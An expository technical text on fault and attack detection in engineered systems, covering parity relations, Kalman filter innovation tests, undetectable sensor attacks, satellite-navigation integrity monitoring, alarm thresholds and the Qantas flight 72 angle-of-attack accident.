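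According to *Parity Functions as Universal Residual Generators and Tool for Fault Detectability Analysis* (Nyberg, 1997), Potter and Suman introduced parity equations in 1977 for readings taken at one moment, and Chow and Willsky extended them to readings over time in 1984. The extension needs a model of how the system changes, such as x(k+1) = Ax(k). Readings from p + 1 successive moments then depend on the starting state through the matrices C, CA, CA², …, CAᵖ. When these are stacked into one tall matrix, any row of weights that gives zero when multiplied by it is a parity relation. If the system has known control inputs, one subtracts their effect first.

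Chow shows that every sensor in such a system has at least one relation with its own past, as long as any control inputs are known. For an object moving at constant velocity, three successive positions satisfy

y(k) − 2y(k−1) + y(k−2) = 0

If the position sensor starts to read 5 metres too far, the left-hand side is 5, then −5, and 0 after that. It stays at 0 because the biased readings match those of an object that really is 5 metres further along.

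Nyberg calls a fault strongly detectable if a constant fault leaves a lasting trace in some residual. He proves that this is a property of the system, so a better residual formula cannot make a fault strongly detectable if the system lacks the necessary relation. The position bias in this example is not strongly detectable. It would be if the quantity decayed by a known 10% per step, because y(k) − 0.9y(k−1) should then be zero, and a constant bias of 5 would leave a residual of 0.5. But that residual is only a tenth of the bias, and it is smaller than the noise in the residual, which has a standard deviation of about 1.35 if the noise in each reading has a standard deviation of 1.

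### When the model is slightly wrong

Parity relations cancel the unknown quantities exactly only if C and A are exactly right. Suppose the second thermometer's scale is uncertain by 10%. Without any new fault, the two thermometers could differ by 1 degree at a temperature of 10 degrees, and by 10 degrees at 100. The larger difference is twice the fault the alarm is supposed to catch.

*Analytical redundancy and the design of robust failure detection systems* (Chow and Willsky, 1984) splits fault detection into two stages, generating residuals and then deciding from them whether a fault has occurred. Chow and Willsky argue that the first stage should provide robustness to modelling errors. This makes sense because the decision rule receives only the residual, in which a modelling error may look the same as a fault.

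Their method is a minimax problem. Let w be the weights of a parity relation and θ the uncertain parameters of the model. The designer chooses the weights that minimize the worst mean squared residual a healthy system could produce:

min over w, max over θ, of E[r²]

A condition on the size of the weights rules out the useless answer w = 0.

In *Redundancy Relations and Robust Failure Detection*, Chow, Lou and colleagues (1984) point out that this problem is hard to solve, that its answer depends on the operating point, as in the thermometer example, and that it does not easily rank the available relations. They propose choosing a finite list of plausible models and collecting the patterns that healthy readings can follow under each. The singular value decomposition, a standard matrix calculation, then finds the weights that come closest to cancelling all these patterns at once. It also measures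 how much healthy readings contribute to each relation's residual, so the designer can rank the relations.

Physical knowledge can achieve the same thing. Chow notes that an aircraft's acceleration is by definition the rate of change of its velocity, but that it also depends on velocity through aerodynamic forces, which engineers know only from imprecise measurements. Errors in the aerodynamic model don't affect a residual based on the definition.

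The most robust relation may barely respond to the fault of interest, so Chow and colleagues also give a version that favours relations whose residual is small in a healthy system and large under a particular fault. Most of this theory assumes linear systems, but *Design of Linear Residual Generators for Combined Fault Detection and Estimation* (Venkateswaran and Kravaris, 2025) derives conditions under which linear residual generators exist for nonlinear systems and applies them to a chemical reactor.

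### The Kalman filter and its innovation

The Kalman filter is the standard way to estimate a changing quantity from noisy readings when the system is linear and the noise is normally distributed. It maintains an estimate and a variance that measures the estimate's uncertainty. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes the filter as repeatedly balancing the model's prediction against the sensor's measurement.

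The simplest example is a random walk, in which the true value changes by a random amount at each step. Let the variance of that change be 1 and the variance of the sensor noise also be 1. Write m for the estimate, P for its variance and z for the new reading. Each step has three parts:

1. Predict. The best guess for the next value is still m, but the value may have moved, so the variance rises to P⁻ = P + 1.
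2. Compare. The innovation is e = z − m, the difference between the reading and the prediction. Its expected variance is S = P⁻ + 1, because the reading adds noise of its own.
3. Correct. The gain is K = P⁻/S. The estimate moves to m + Ke, and its variance falls to (1 − K)P⁻.

The gain is close to 1 when the prediction is poor and the sensor is precise, so the estimate follows the reading. It is close to 0 when the sensor is much noisier than the prediction.

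After a few steps, the variance settles at the value that one full cycle leaves unchanged. That value satisfies P = (P + 1)/(P + 2), so P ≈ 0.618, and the filter's reported standard deviation is √0.618 ≈ 0.79. The gain is also about 0.618, and S is about 2.618.

The innovation is a residual, because it compares a reading with a prediction made without that reading. To judge its size, engineers compute the normalized innovation squared:

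d = e²/S, or d = eᵀS⁻¹e for several measurements at once

If the model is right, d is distributed as a sum of squared standard normal variables, one per measurement. This is a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom per measurement. With one measurement, d averages 1 and exceeds 3.84 5% of the time, so a threshold of 3.84 gives a 5% false alarm rate.

Provided S is accurate, the test works well for large errors that are sudden and brief, because the prediction usually still comes from good readings. *Schur-Neural KF* (2026) presents a filter with learned corrections and tests it on 1,500 simulated journeys of a wheeled robot. On clean data, the statistic averaged 1.945 against a theoretical 2, and 95.4% of values fell below the 95% limit. In a second experiment, each step had a 10% chance of a bearing error nine to eleven times the normal noise, and the filter skipped any reading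 that failed the test.

The test has less power when the filter's estimate is uncertain, because a larger S makes the same innovation less statistically significant. For this reason, the detector in *Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) stops declaring new faults while the filter's variance is above a set limit.

Rejecting outliers also lowers the average of d among the readings that remain. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) warns against the common practice of comparing that average with the theoretical value for all readings. With one measurement and a threshold of 3.84, the accepted values in a healthy filter average about 0.76 instead of 1. An engineer who expected 1 might conclude that the filter was too cautious.

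### Why the reported uncertainty misses a biased sensor

The estimate depends on the reading z, but P, S and K depend only on the model and the assumed noise levels. The reported standard deviation would therefore still be 0.79 if the sensor returned random numbers. P, S and K are also independent of the readings in a linear Kalman filter with many variables, and Willsky (1984), in *Detection of Abrupt Changes in Dynamic Systems*, notes that engineers calculate them off-line.

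That standard deviation is the filter's equivalent of a confidence score. Unlike a neural network's confidence, it does not vary with the input, so it is even less useful for detecting a fault.

Suppose the sensor in the random-walk example suddenly starts reading 5 too high and stays that way. The table tracks the effect of this bias. Its test values are calculated without noise, but the chance of an alarm takes noise into account.

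| Reading after the fault | Innovation due to bias | Test value d | Chance of an alarm | Error in the estimate | Reported standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 9.5 | 87% | 3.09 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 1.91 | 1.4 | 22% | 4.27 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.2 | 7% | 4.72 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 5% | 4.89 | 0.79 |

At the first false reading, the test value is well above the threshold of 3.84. But the filter then moves its estimate 62% of the way towards that reading, so the next innovation is much smaller. By the fourth reading, the chance of an alarm is back at the false alarm rate, while the estimate is off by more than six reported standard deviations. If the alarm doesn't go off in the first reading or two, it will probably never detect the fault.

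A fault that grows slowly does not produce even one large innovation. If the bias increases by 0.1 per reading, it reaches 5 after 50 readings, but its contribution to the innovation never exceeds about 0.16. The test value due to the bias stays at or below 0.01, while the estimate ends up almost 5 too high.

If the filter also has a second sensor, identical but healthy, the estimate settles halfway between the two sensors' readings, so one innovation stays near 2.5 and the other near −2.5. The bias contributes about 15.8 to the test value at first, and this settles at 12.5. The 5% threshold for two measurements is 5.99, so the alarm sounds on about nine readings in ten for as long as the fault lasts. The reported standard deviation still doesn't reveal the fault. It is 0.61, lower than with one sensor because the filter has more data, even though the estimate is off by 2.5.

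A filter that only compares a sensor's readings with that sensor's past readings can detect the sudden onset of a fault, but it may then adapt to the false readings. Detecting a slow or persistent fault therefore requires a second source whose readings can differ from the faulty sensor's for as long as the fault lasts.

A common remedy is to have the filter estimate the bias as an extra unknown, which *Data Assimilation in the Geosciences* (2017) describes as state augmentation. This requires information that distinguishes the bias from a real change, which a single sensor measuring a random walk does not provide.

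Extra unknowns can also hide errors. *When Your State Estimator Has Lost The Plot* (Lanegger, Oleynikova and colleagues, 2026) studies software that estimates a drone's position by combining motion sensors with a camera, lidar or radar. It reports that such software can attribute unexpected disturbances to bias in the motion sensors. The residuals then stay small and the reported uncertainty looks consistent, even though the position is wrong. In tests that used fast movements and featureless surfaces to provoke failures in a camera-based system, the true error went well outside the reported three-standard-deviation range on two of the three axes.

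This system is nonlinear, and the software approximates its equations around the current estimate, so its reported uncertainty can depend somewhat on the readings. The uncertainty was still not a reliable warning. Lanegger and colleagues instead looked for unusual high-frequency jitter in the estimated velocity. This method detected 51% to 58% of labelled failures across three systems, but slow, smooth drift remained hard to detect.

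A filter can pass the innovation test and still report the wrong uncertainty. A stricter test divides the squared error of the estimate by its reported variance, but this requires knowing the true value. In the one-sensor example, that ratio should average 1, but the bias pushes it to about 40 while the innovation test returns to normal. *5G ISAC-Based UAV Detection and 3-D Tracking Using Uplink Sounding Reference Signals* (2026) reports that, in a simulation that tracked drones with mobile-network signals, the two tests were off in opposite directions, and no single setting for the measurement noise made the filter consistent.

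### Faults that leave no residual

Redundant measurements have a blind spot of their own. If the fault can be written as f = Cδ for some vector δ, then

Vf = VCδ = 0

for every parity relation V. Mathematicians call the set of all such vectors the range of C. A fault in this range changes the readings exactly as a real change δ in the measured quantities would. In the pipe example, if the inflow meter and one outflow meter both read 2 too high, the books still balance, and the readings describe a slightly larger flow. The same fault in both thermometers is another case.

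Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, worked out the limits of attack detection for systems such as power grids and water networks. They assume an attacker who knows the whole system and its current state. A static monitor, which checks the readings at each moment separately, misses a sensor attack whenever the false signal stays in the range of C, the matrix that maps the system's state to its sensor readings. It also misses every attack that changes only the physical system, such as stealing water, because the readings remain consistent with each other.

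A dynamic monitor knows how the system evolves and can compare readings over time. It misses an attack only if the readings under attack match those the healthy system would have produced from some other starting state. For a system ẋ = Ax + Bu with readings y = Cx + Du, where u is the attack, undetectable attacks exist if and only if there are a number s, a vector g and a nonzero vector x such that

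(sI − A)x − Bg = 0

Cx + Dg = 0

The first equation describes a motion that the system can follow under the attack, growing or shrinking at the rate s. The second means that this motion does not affect the readings. Since the system is linear, the attacker can add the motion to normal operation without changing what the monitor receives.

If the attacker can only falsify sensors, B is zero and the first equation becomes Ax = sx. The motion must then be one the system could follow on its own, and the false signals must match the effect of that motion on every sensor that would register it. A constant bias in the only thermometer meets these conditions if the temperature can stay constant at any level.

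Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that injecting a secret test signal into the system and watching the response does not eliminate undetectable attacks. In a linear system, the response to the test signal simply adds to everything else, so an attack that was invisible before remains invisible. Test signals do catch some weaker attacks, such as replaying old sensor recordings. Noise does not expose undetectable attacks either, and it makes it easier for the attacker to hide small changes.

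These results are a worst case because they assume an all-knowing attacker. An accidental fault rarely resembles a complicated motion across many sensors, but a constant bias, or the same error in every sensor of one type, can occur without an attacker.

### The security index

The security index δ, as used by Chong and Kuijper (2016) in *Vulnerability of linear systems against sensor attacks*, is the smallest number of sensors that would have to be wrong for corrupted readings to look healthy. It is calculated from every history of readings that the healthy, noise-free system could produce, except the one in which all readings are zero. Each history has some number of sensors that ever show a nonzero reading, and δ is the smallest of these numbers.

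The difference between two healthy histories of a linear system is itself a healthy history, so any two differ in at least δ sensors. An attacker who corrupts fewer than δ sensors therefore cannot turn one healthy history into another, so the readings will be inconsistent. If the attacker corrupts fewer than δ/2, only one healthy history is close enough to explain the readings, so the operator can also recover the correct values. Chong and Kuijper took this idea from error-correcting codes, which repair garbled messages.

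Three thermometers in one tank have an index of 3, so the operator can detect errors in any two and correct an error in any one. Two thermometers have an index of 2, which is enough to detect one error but not to correct it. The three flow meters also have an index of 2, because a change in one outflow shows up on just two meters.

In an example from the paper, the redundancy comes entirely from comparing readings over time. Two sensors measure the sum and the difference of two quantities that change at different known rates. At any moment, there are two readings and two unknowns, so every pair of readings is possible and there is no static residual. Over time, each sensor's readings must follow a mixture of the two rates. Changing either quantity affects both sensors, so the index is 2. If the two rates were equal, the index would drop to 1, because the quantities could change in a way that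 only one sensor registered.

The index describes the weakest part of a system. Adding a humidity sensor to the tank with three thermometers lowers the index from 3 to 1 if no other measurement is related to humidity. The thermometers can still be checked against each other, but a false humidity reading can go undetected.

The index also counts corrupted sensors, not the causes of corruption. It may take three separate faults to make three thermometers agree on a wrong temperature, but one fault is enough if it is in a shared power supply and shifts all their readings by the same amount.

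## Engineering practice: setting the alarm, locating the fault and recovering

Once there is a residual, an engineer has to decide how large it must be to count as a fault, which component caused it and what the system should do next. These steps are the detection, isolation and recovery in FDIR.

Some faults can be detected without a residual. In *Flight-Ready Precise and Robust Carrier-Phase GNSS Navigation Software for Distributed Space Systems*, Low, Bell and D'Amico (2025) list checks that spacecraft flying in formation should run before their navigation filter uses a measurement. The software rejects signals that are too weak, distances that are physically impossible and data with outdated time stamps. A false but plausible reading passes all of these checks, so detecting it requires comparing it with other information.

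### Setting the threshold

The threshold depends on how many false alarms the operator will tolerate. For the two thermometers in the previous section, a threshold of 2.33 degrees gave a 5% false alarm rate. With one reading per second, that means a false alarm every 20 seconds on average. An operator who wants only one a year must cut the chance per reading to about 3 in 100 million. If the noise is normally distributed and independent from one reading to the next, the threshold rises to 7.8 degrees in either direction. A 5-degree fault then sets off the alarm on only 2.3% of readings.

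A persistence count raises the alarm only after several readings in a row exceed the threshold. Three large residuals in a row with the same sign rarely occur by chance, so the threshold can drop to 4.0 degrees without adding false alarms, but even an enormous fault takes three readings to detect.

A cumulative sum adds up small discrepancies. After each reading, the software updates a total S:

S ← max(0, S + r − k)

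where r is the residual and k is a fixed allowance. The alarm sounds when S exceeds a limit h. In a healthy system r averages zero, so the allowance keeps pulling the total back down. A lasting fault larger than k pushes it up a little with each reading. A second total, with the sign of r reversed, covers faults in the other direction. With k set to 1 degree, a limit of about 16 gives one false alarm a year.

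The table compares the three rules when each produces one false alarm a year. The delays are averages calculated for this illustration, assuming one reading per second.

| Rule | Delay for a 5-degree fault | Delay for a 2-degree fault |
|---|---|---|
| One reading beyond 7.8 degrees | 44 seconds | 14.5 hours |
| Three in a row beyond 4.0 degrees | 5 seconds | 33 minutes |
| Cumulative sum | 4 seconds | 17 seconds |

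The cumulative sum is far better at detecting the small fault, but it is the most sensitive to errors in the model. If two healthy thermometers differ by a constant 2 degrees because of calibration, it raises a false alarm in about 17 seconds. If the noise drifts instead of being independent, large residuals come in runs, so both the persistence count and the cumulative sum produce more false alarms than this calculation predicts.

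Engineers therefore often set thresholds from recordings of the healthy system. Touma, Daş and colleagues (2025), in *AI Space Cortex*, did this for a robot arm at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, a testbed for landers that would collect samples on icy moons such as Europa. Their diagnosis software, MONSID, has separate limits for the size and duration of an inconsistency. They set the size limits from the noise in normal data and note that a flight mission would fine-tune the settings to balance false alarms against missed detections. *Finding faults* (2021), a review of fault diagnosis in industrial systems, describes the same trade-off in a monitor that compares a servo's position with a model's prediction. The monitor's designers tuned Kalman filters to detect faults reliably without reacting to normal changes in the environment.

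### Finding the faulty sensor

Suppose three thermometers in one tank, A, B and C, read 20.1, 19.9 and 26.0 degrees. The differences between them are:

- A and B: 0.2
- A and C: 5.9
- B and C: 6.1

C is probably faulty, because A and B agree and both large differences involve C. A single fault in any of the three would leave only the difference between the other two small, so each fault produces a different pattern.

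With only A and C, the operator could not tell which was wrong, because C reading too high and A reading too low would produce the same difference.

Comparing three sensors can also single out the wrong one. Suppose the true temperature is 20 degrees and a heater too close to A and B makes them read 26.1 and 25.9, while C correctly reads 20.0. C is again the odd one out, so software that excludes the outlier would discard the only correct reading. Taking the median would give 25.9. Accident investigators have documented healthy sensors being outvoted in this way. The comparison identifies the faulty sensor only if no two sensors are wrong in the same direction by a similar amount.

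### Ambiguity groups

In a larger system, several faults may produce the same pattern of residuals. Engineers call these faults an ambiguity group, because the diagnosis can narrow the cause to the group but no further. *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an account of software for human missions to the Moon and Mars, describes a diagnosis tool called TEAMS that finds the smallest set of possible failures that could explain the failed tests and reports it as an ambiguity group.

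MONSID uses a model of the lander's seven-joint arm. The model takes the angle commanded for each joint, the angle measured by an encoder (a position sensor in the motor), the joint's speed and the position of the arm's tip as seen by a camera. The software works forward from the commands to the position of the tip, and backward from the measurements to the commands. This produces several values for the same physical quantity, and the software checks whether they agree.

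The model's layout determines the ambiguity groups, so engineers can find them before anything breaks. Touma and colleagues found that every encoder was alone in its group, so the software should identify a faulty encoder exactly. Each joint's motor shared a group with the command sent to it. The arm's geometry shared a group with the camera's measurement of the tip, so a bent link and a wrong camera measurement would look the same. An operator who trusted the camera could look through its images for the bend. Additional sensors can split a group, but this arm's sensors were already fixed.

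The researchers tested MONSID by adding a false bias to the readings of several encoders. In the run they show, it detected the fault shortly after it began and correctly identified the encoder in joint 6, at the wrist, as the source. They did not test motor faults or bent links, so the groups for those faults are predictions from the model.

### What to do after finding a fault

The simplest way to recover is to exclude the faulty channel, but this requires knowing which one it is, and it reduces redundancy. If the operator of the three thermometers excludes C, the remaining two can still reveal another fault, but not which of them has it.

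If there is no spare channel, the system can substitute an estimate. Low and colleagues' navigation software has to predict the spacecraft's path when satellite measurements are missing. The prediction becomes less accurate over time, so the requirements set both a maximum error and how long the prediction must stay within it.

A system can also respond to a fault by reducing what it does. Two spacecraft in formation need a radio link to work out their relative position precisely. If the link is down for longer than a set time, each spacecraft estimates only its own position, and the software needs a rule for returning to precise navigation afterwards. When an estimate looks anomalous, the software is required to flag that it cannot provide one and to include status data.

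The most drastic option is safe mode, in which the spacecraft turns off everything non-essential and keeps in contact with Earth while engineers look for the cause. The spacecraft doesn't have to locate the fault itself, but this takes time. A lander on Europa would have a limited battery and might be able to communicate with Earth for only about 40 of every 85 hours. Touma and colleagues therefore want such a lander to recover on its own where possible, by retrying an action, restarting a component or recalibrating a damaged arm.

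The right choice depends on the fault and on what the spacecraft is doing. *Finding faults* reports that earlier Mars rovers handled faults separately in each subsystem, but Curiosity has a central fault protection engine with a suitable response for each situation its monitors can signal.

### Why abstaining is a weaker response

A model that abstains because its confidence is low has raised the alarm but has not located the fault or recovered from it. Its confidence may be low because the case is hard, in which case a larger model or a human expert may be able to resolve it, or because the lens is dirty and needs cleaning.

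*Knowledge-Guided Floodwater Level Reasoning for Cloud-Edge Collaborative Monitoring* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with this problem. A small roadside computer runs a model that grades floodwater into four levels from a camera image. The model answers three times, and the system sends the image to a cloud server for review if the answers differ, if any answer fails a check of its format or reasoning, or if the model gives the chosen level too low a probability. The researchers set the probability thresholds on validation images, aiming for an error rate of at most 5% among the answers accepted at the roadside.

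This worked well on 1,000 street-camera images from outside the training data. The roadside model got 124 of them wrong. The system sent 253 images to the cloud, including 101 of those errors, so only 23 of the 747 answers it accepted from the roadside model were wrong. None of the 23 confused a low-risk flood level with a high-risk one.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a valid image. They expect a dirty lens or a frame corrupted in transmission to lower confidence too, so the system would treat the image as a hard case and send it to the cloud. The server would then use computing time on an image that cannot give a useful answer, and nobody would learn that the camera needed attention. They suggest checking sharpness, brightness and blockage before the model runs, so that the system can report a sensor fault. They have not built this check or tested whether a bad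 image does lower confidence. If confidence stayed high, the system would accept the answer at the roadside.

### Satellite navigation: detecting a bad satellite

Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) lets a satellite navigation receiver check its own measurements, and aircraft have used it since the mid-1990s. The receiver measures its distance to each of n satellites. It has four unknowns to solve for: three position coordinates and the error of its own clock. Joerger and Pervan (2016), in *Fault Detection and Exclusion Using Solution Separation and Chi-Squared ARAIM*, set out the calculation. After dividing each measurement by the standard deviation of its noise, the receiver has

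z = Hx + v + f

where z contains the measurements, x the four unknowns, v the noise and f any fault. The matrix H describes the directions to the satellites. The receiver then takes three steps:

1. It finds the least-squares solution, the position and clock error that fit all the measurements best: x̂ = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀz.
2. It calculates the residuals, r = z − Hx̂, and adds up their squares: q² = rᵀr.
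3. It raises an alarm if q² exceeds a threshold T.

The sum q² equals the sum of squares of a full set of independent, suitably scaled parity relations. Without a fault, it follows a chi-square distribution with n − 4 degrees of freedom, because fitting the four unknowns uses up four measurements.

With four satellites, some position always fits the measurements exactly, so the residuals are zero even if one satellite's measurement is badly wrong. Five satellites leave one degree of freedom, enough to detect a single faulty satellite. Excluding that satellite requires six, so that the five left after removing a suspect can still be checked against each other. These numbers apply to satellites from one system, such as GPS, because each additional system, such as Europe's Galileo, adds another clock unknown.

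Suppose a receiver sees six satellites and the acceptable probability of a false alarm is 1 in 100,000. With two degrees of freedom, the chance that q² exceeds T without a fault is exp(−T/2), so

T = −2 ln(0.00001) ≈ 23.0

The three thermometers also have two degrees of freedom, from three readings and one unknown. Their average is 22.0 degrees, so the residuals are −1.9, −2.1 and 4.0. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 degree, q² is 24.0, just enough to set off the alarm. The faulty reading pulls the estimate towards itself, which shrinks its own residual and gives the two good sensors residuals of about 2 degrees.

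### Excluding it

After an alarm, the receiver removes one suspect measurement at a time and tests whether the rest agree. Joerger and Pervan point out that if more than one removal passes this test, the receiver may choose any of them, and so may exclude the wrong measurement.

A threshold that avoids false alarms in detection can be too lenient for exclusion, as the thermometers show. With two readings left, q² is half the square of their difference, which is 0.02 for A and B, 17.4 for A and C, and 18.6 for B and C. For a false alarm probability of 1 in 100,000, the threshold with one degree of freedom is 19.5, so all three pairs pass and the test does not identify the faulty sensor. If the operator accepts a false alarm probability of 1 in 1,000 for this second test, the threshold drops to 10.8 and only A and B pass, so the test excludes C.

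If no choice passes, the aircraft has to abandon the approach. Exclusion makes such interruptions less frequent, but Joerger and Pervan stress that it also increases the risk of using a wrong position without a warning. Both effects matter more as receivers use more satellites, because more satellites can fail.

### Protection level and alert limit

Even a well-designed test misses some faults, so RAIM also calculates how large an undetected position error could be. The alert limit is the largest error that is safe for the operation. *Advanced RAIM User Algorithm Description* (Blanch, Walter and colleagues) gives the figures for landing approaches with vertical guidance. On an approach that allows descent to 250 feet, the pilot must get a warning within six seconds if the vertical error exceeds 50 metres, and the chance of a missed warning must be below 1 in 10 million. For descent to 200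 feet, the limit is 35 metres.

The protection level is a bound that the actual error should exceed with a probability of at most about 1 in 10 million. The receiver may use the position for the approach only if the protection level is below the alert limit.

Blanch and colleagues use a method called solution separation. A satellite navigation receiver has a list of possible faults. For each fault k, it calculates a second position without the suspect satellites and compares it with the position based on all of them. If the two differ by more than a threshold Tₖ, the receiver raises an alarm.

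Now suppose fault k is real but the alarm stays silent. The second position does not use the faulty satellites, so its error comes only from ordinary noise, with standard deviation σₖ, and a small bias of at most bₖ. The position in use is within Tₖ of it. The chance that the vertical error exceeds L in a given direction is therefore at most about Q((L − Tₖ − bₖ)/σₖ), where Q(u) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds u. The vertical protection level is the value of L that solves

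2Q((L − b₀)/σ₀) + Σₖ pₖ Q((L − Tₖ − bₖ)/σₖ) = risk budget

Here pₖ is the probability of fault k, and the first term covers errors when there is no fault. The budget is slightly less than 1 in 10 million because the designers set aside part of that total for combinations of faults too rare to monitor.

Suppose one fault has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and is allotted 1 in 100 million from the budget. Then Q must be 1 in 10,000, so L is 3.72 standard deviations beyond Tₖ + bₖ. If Tₖ is 11 metres, bₖ is 1 metre and σₖ is 3 metres, L is about 23 metres, which is below the 35-metre limit. If the satellites are badly placed and both Tₖ and σₖ double, L rises to about 45 metres. The aircraft then cannot use this approach procedure, even if every satellite is working, because the test would be too weak to catch a dangerous fault.

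A confidence score includes no such allowance for faults that the check misses. Even a certified selective risk applies only to inputs like those used for calibration. An equivalent for an image classifier would have to give the probability of a wrong answer when the camera has failed but the classifier has still accepted the image.

The protection level depends on the right list of faults and realistic probabilities for them. In the advanced version of RAIM, a ground system works out these figures and broadcasts them to aircraft. The receiver also runs the chi-square test to check the list. If that test fails while every solution separation test passes, the fault is probably not on the list. The receiver then treats the protection level as invalid and does not try to exclude anything.

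### Common-mode faults

Redundancy helps most when faults are independent. Suppose each of three sensors has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing during a flight. If they fail independently, the chance that at least two fail is about 3 in a million. Now suppose a shared cause, such as a faulty power supply, also has a 1 in 20,000 chance of disabling two or more of them. That is a twentieth of a single sensor's chance of failing, but it makes a multiple failure about 18 times as likely. Adding a fourth sensor on the same power supply would barely help.

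Blanch and colleagues include one type of common-mode fault in the list of faults that Advanced RAIM checks for, namely a single fault that affects many satellites of the same system. The receiver checks for it by calculating a position without any of that system's satellites, which works only if it can see enough satellites from another system. So the designers have to anticipate the shared cause and provide measurements that it does not affect.

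Self-driving cars combine cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. These sensors work on different physical principles, so they should rarely fail together. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, review the faults of all three and agree that this often holds for a single environmental problem. Direct sunlight may blind a camera, for example, while the radar continues to measure distances. They argue that redundancy alone may not be enough when degradations are correlated across sensor types, and they identify three categories of fault for which the usual assumptions of sensor fusion can fail:

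- Software faults can freeze or delay data before the car combines it. An old frame may look perfectly normal.
- Calibration faults change the assumed position or angle of a sensor relative to the car. The sensors then disagree about where objects are, although each still appears healthy when checked separately.
- Combined faults arise when two problems interact, as when moisture enters a cracked lens. The result can resemble ordinary variation in the scene, and a detector designed for single faults may miss it.

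Many fusion methods give less weight to a degraded sensor. Possenti and colleagues note that this can hide the problem without identifying which sensor is faulty or why. They recommend comparing different types of sensor to find calibration faults, and checking time stamps and frame order to find software faults. A time stamp may show that a sharp but frozen image is old, which the model's confidence in the image does not.

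The researchers' taxonomy reviews known mechanisms but does not estimate how often each occurs. They derived the combined faults by pairing single faults from the other categories. They also released software that adds 94 types of simulated fault to recorded driving data. The software processes camera, lidar and radar data independently, and they have not yet used it to measure how well fusion or fault detection handles these faults.

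## Accident reports: sensors that reported themselves healthy

Airliners carry flight recorders, so investigators can often reconstruct what each sensor reported before an accident and how the flight computers used the readings. The accidents below all involve the angle of attack, which is the angle at which the oncoming air meets the aircraft. If this angle grows too large, the wings stall and lose much of their lift, so some airliners have software that pushes the nose down when the measured angle is high. A falsely high reading can make this software put a sound aircraft into a dive, and a falsely low reading can keep it from responding to a real stall.

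### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet with 315 people on board. Its three air data inertial reference units each supplied air data, such as airspeed and angle of attack, and inertial data, such as pitch. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), describes how unit 1 began to send spikes, or brief false values, on all flight parameters. The other two units worked normally throughout.

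Two minutes later the aircraft's nose suddenly dropped to 8.4 degrees below the horizon. The aircraft lost 690 feet in 23 seconds, throwing almost everyone who wasn't strapped in against the ceiling. A second, milder dive followed within three minutes. At least 119 people were hurt, 12 of them seriously.

Unit 1 marked the false air data that caused the dives as valid and sent no fault message about it. The same failure also corrupted the unit's inertial data, which it did flag as invalid and report in a fault message. The inertial errors were more systematic, while the air data errors were intermittent.

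The unit's built-in tests covered almost every problem its designers expected, but none was designed to detect this one. Many of the spikes arose when the unit's processor attached the label of one parameter to the value of another, so the unit could send out some other quantity as an angle of attack. Built-in tests have an advantage over a neural network's confidence because they can examine the hardware that produces a number as well as the number itself, but they cover only the failures that someone thought to test for.

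The inertial fault message could have served as a warning about all of unit 1, but the prescribed response was to switch the captain's attitude and heading data to unit 3. The crew did this before the second dive, and the flight computers kept using unit 1's angle of attack.

### How the spikes got past the comparison

The flight computers did not rely on the validity flags alone. They compared the angle of attack from all three units, using these rules:

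1. Normally, the computer used the average of readings 1 and 2 and limited how fast the result could change.
2. If reading 1 or 2 differed from the median of all three by more than a threshold, the computer held the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
3. If the difference lasted more than one second, the computer rejected that unit's air data and used the other two units from then on.
4. If it had rejected neither unit when the 1.2 seconds ended, it took the current average of readings 1 and 2 for one sample, without checking it against the median or limiting its rate of change.

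The last rule let the spikes through. Airbus's simulations reproduced the first dive with a true angle of 2.3 degrees and two spikes from unit 1. The first spike started the hold and ended in under a second, too soon for the computer to reject the unit. The second, at 50.6 degrees, was present when the hold ended. The computer averaged it with the correct reading from unit 2:

(50.6 + 2.3) / 2 ≈ 26 degrees

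It responded to this apparent stall by moving the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail, 10 degrees nose-down. Once the spike had passed, the rate-of-change limit slowed the return to the true value. The captain's sidestick had no effect on the aircraft's pitch for about 1.8 seconds. Unit 3 was working, so the median of the three readings would have stayed close to the true angle throughout.

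The comparison handled most other false patterns well, as the table shows.

| False pattern | Effect on the angle the computer used |
|---|---|
| Large, lasting jump in sensor 1 | None; the computer rejected the unit |
| Jump too small to reach the threshold | Constant but very minor |
| Steady drift in sensor 1 | Brief and minor, until the drift reached the threshold |
| One short spike | None |
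| Further spikes that ended within the 1.2-second hold | None |
| Second spike present when the hold ended | Large error |
| Similar errors in two sensors at once | The computer rejected the correct sensor |

The one-second rule is a persistence count like those in the previous section, and it shares their weakness against intermittent faults. These rules treated a unit that had been spiking for two minutes the same as one that had spiked once. A rule that counted repeated spikes might have excluded unit 1 before the first dive.

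When Airbus developed the software in the early 1990s, its safety assessment did not fully consider frequent spikes from one unit, which ATSB (2011) lists as a separate safety issue. After the accident, Airbus redesigned the angle-of-attack rules and reviewed how the computers process every other parameter from these units, looking at the size, duration and frequency of possible spikes. It also reviewed the equivalent software on the A320 and A380.

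The alarms that did sound during the dives identified the wrong components. Each flight computer has two channels that calculate the required elevator movement separately and check each other. The channels read the sensors at slightly different moments, so the spikes made them briefly disagree. That residual was genuine, but the system wrongly attributed it to faults in the flight computers, which were all working as designed. The crew followed instructions and reset one of them. After the second dive, the system had marked so many as faulty that it switched to a backup mode and lost automatic trim.

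The captain made a better diagnosis by comparing instruments. The speed and altitude on his own display were fluctuating, while the first officer's display and the standby instruments were steady, so he flew by those. This did not stop the computers from using the false data.

### Two frozen sensors near Perpignan

Airbus had recognized during development that two similar errors would make an A330 reject the correct sensor, as in the last case in the table, but it judged a simultaneous failure of two units to be extremely improbable. Seven weeks after the Qantas accident, two angle-of-attack sensors froze at almost the same angle on an Airbus A320, a smaller aircraft with different rules for processing the readings.

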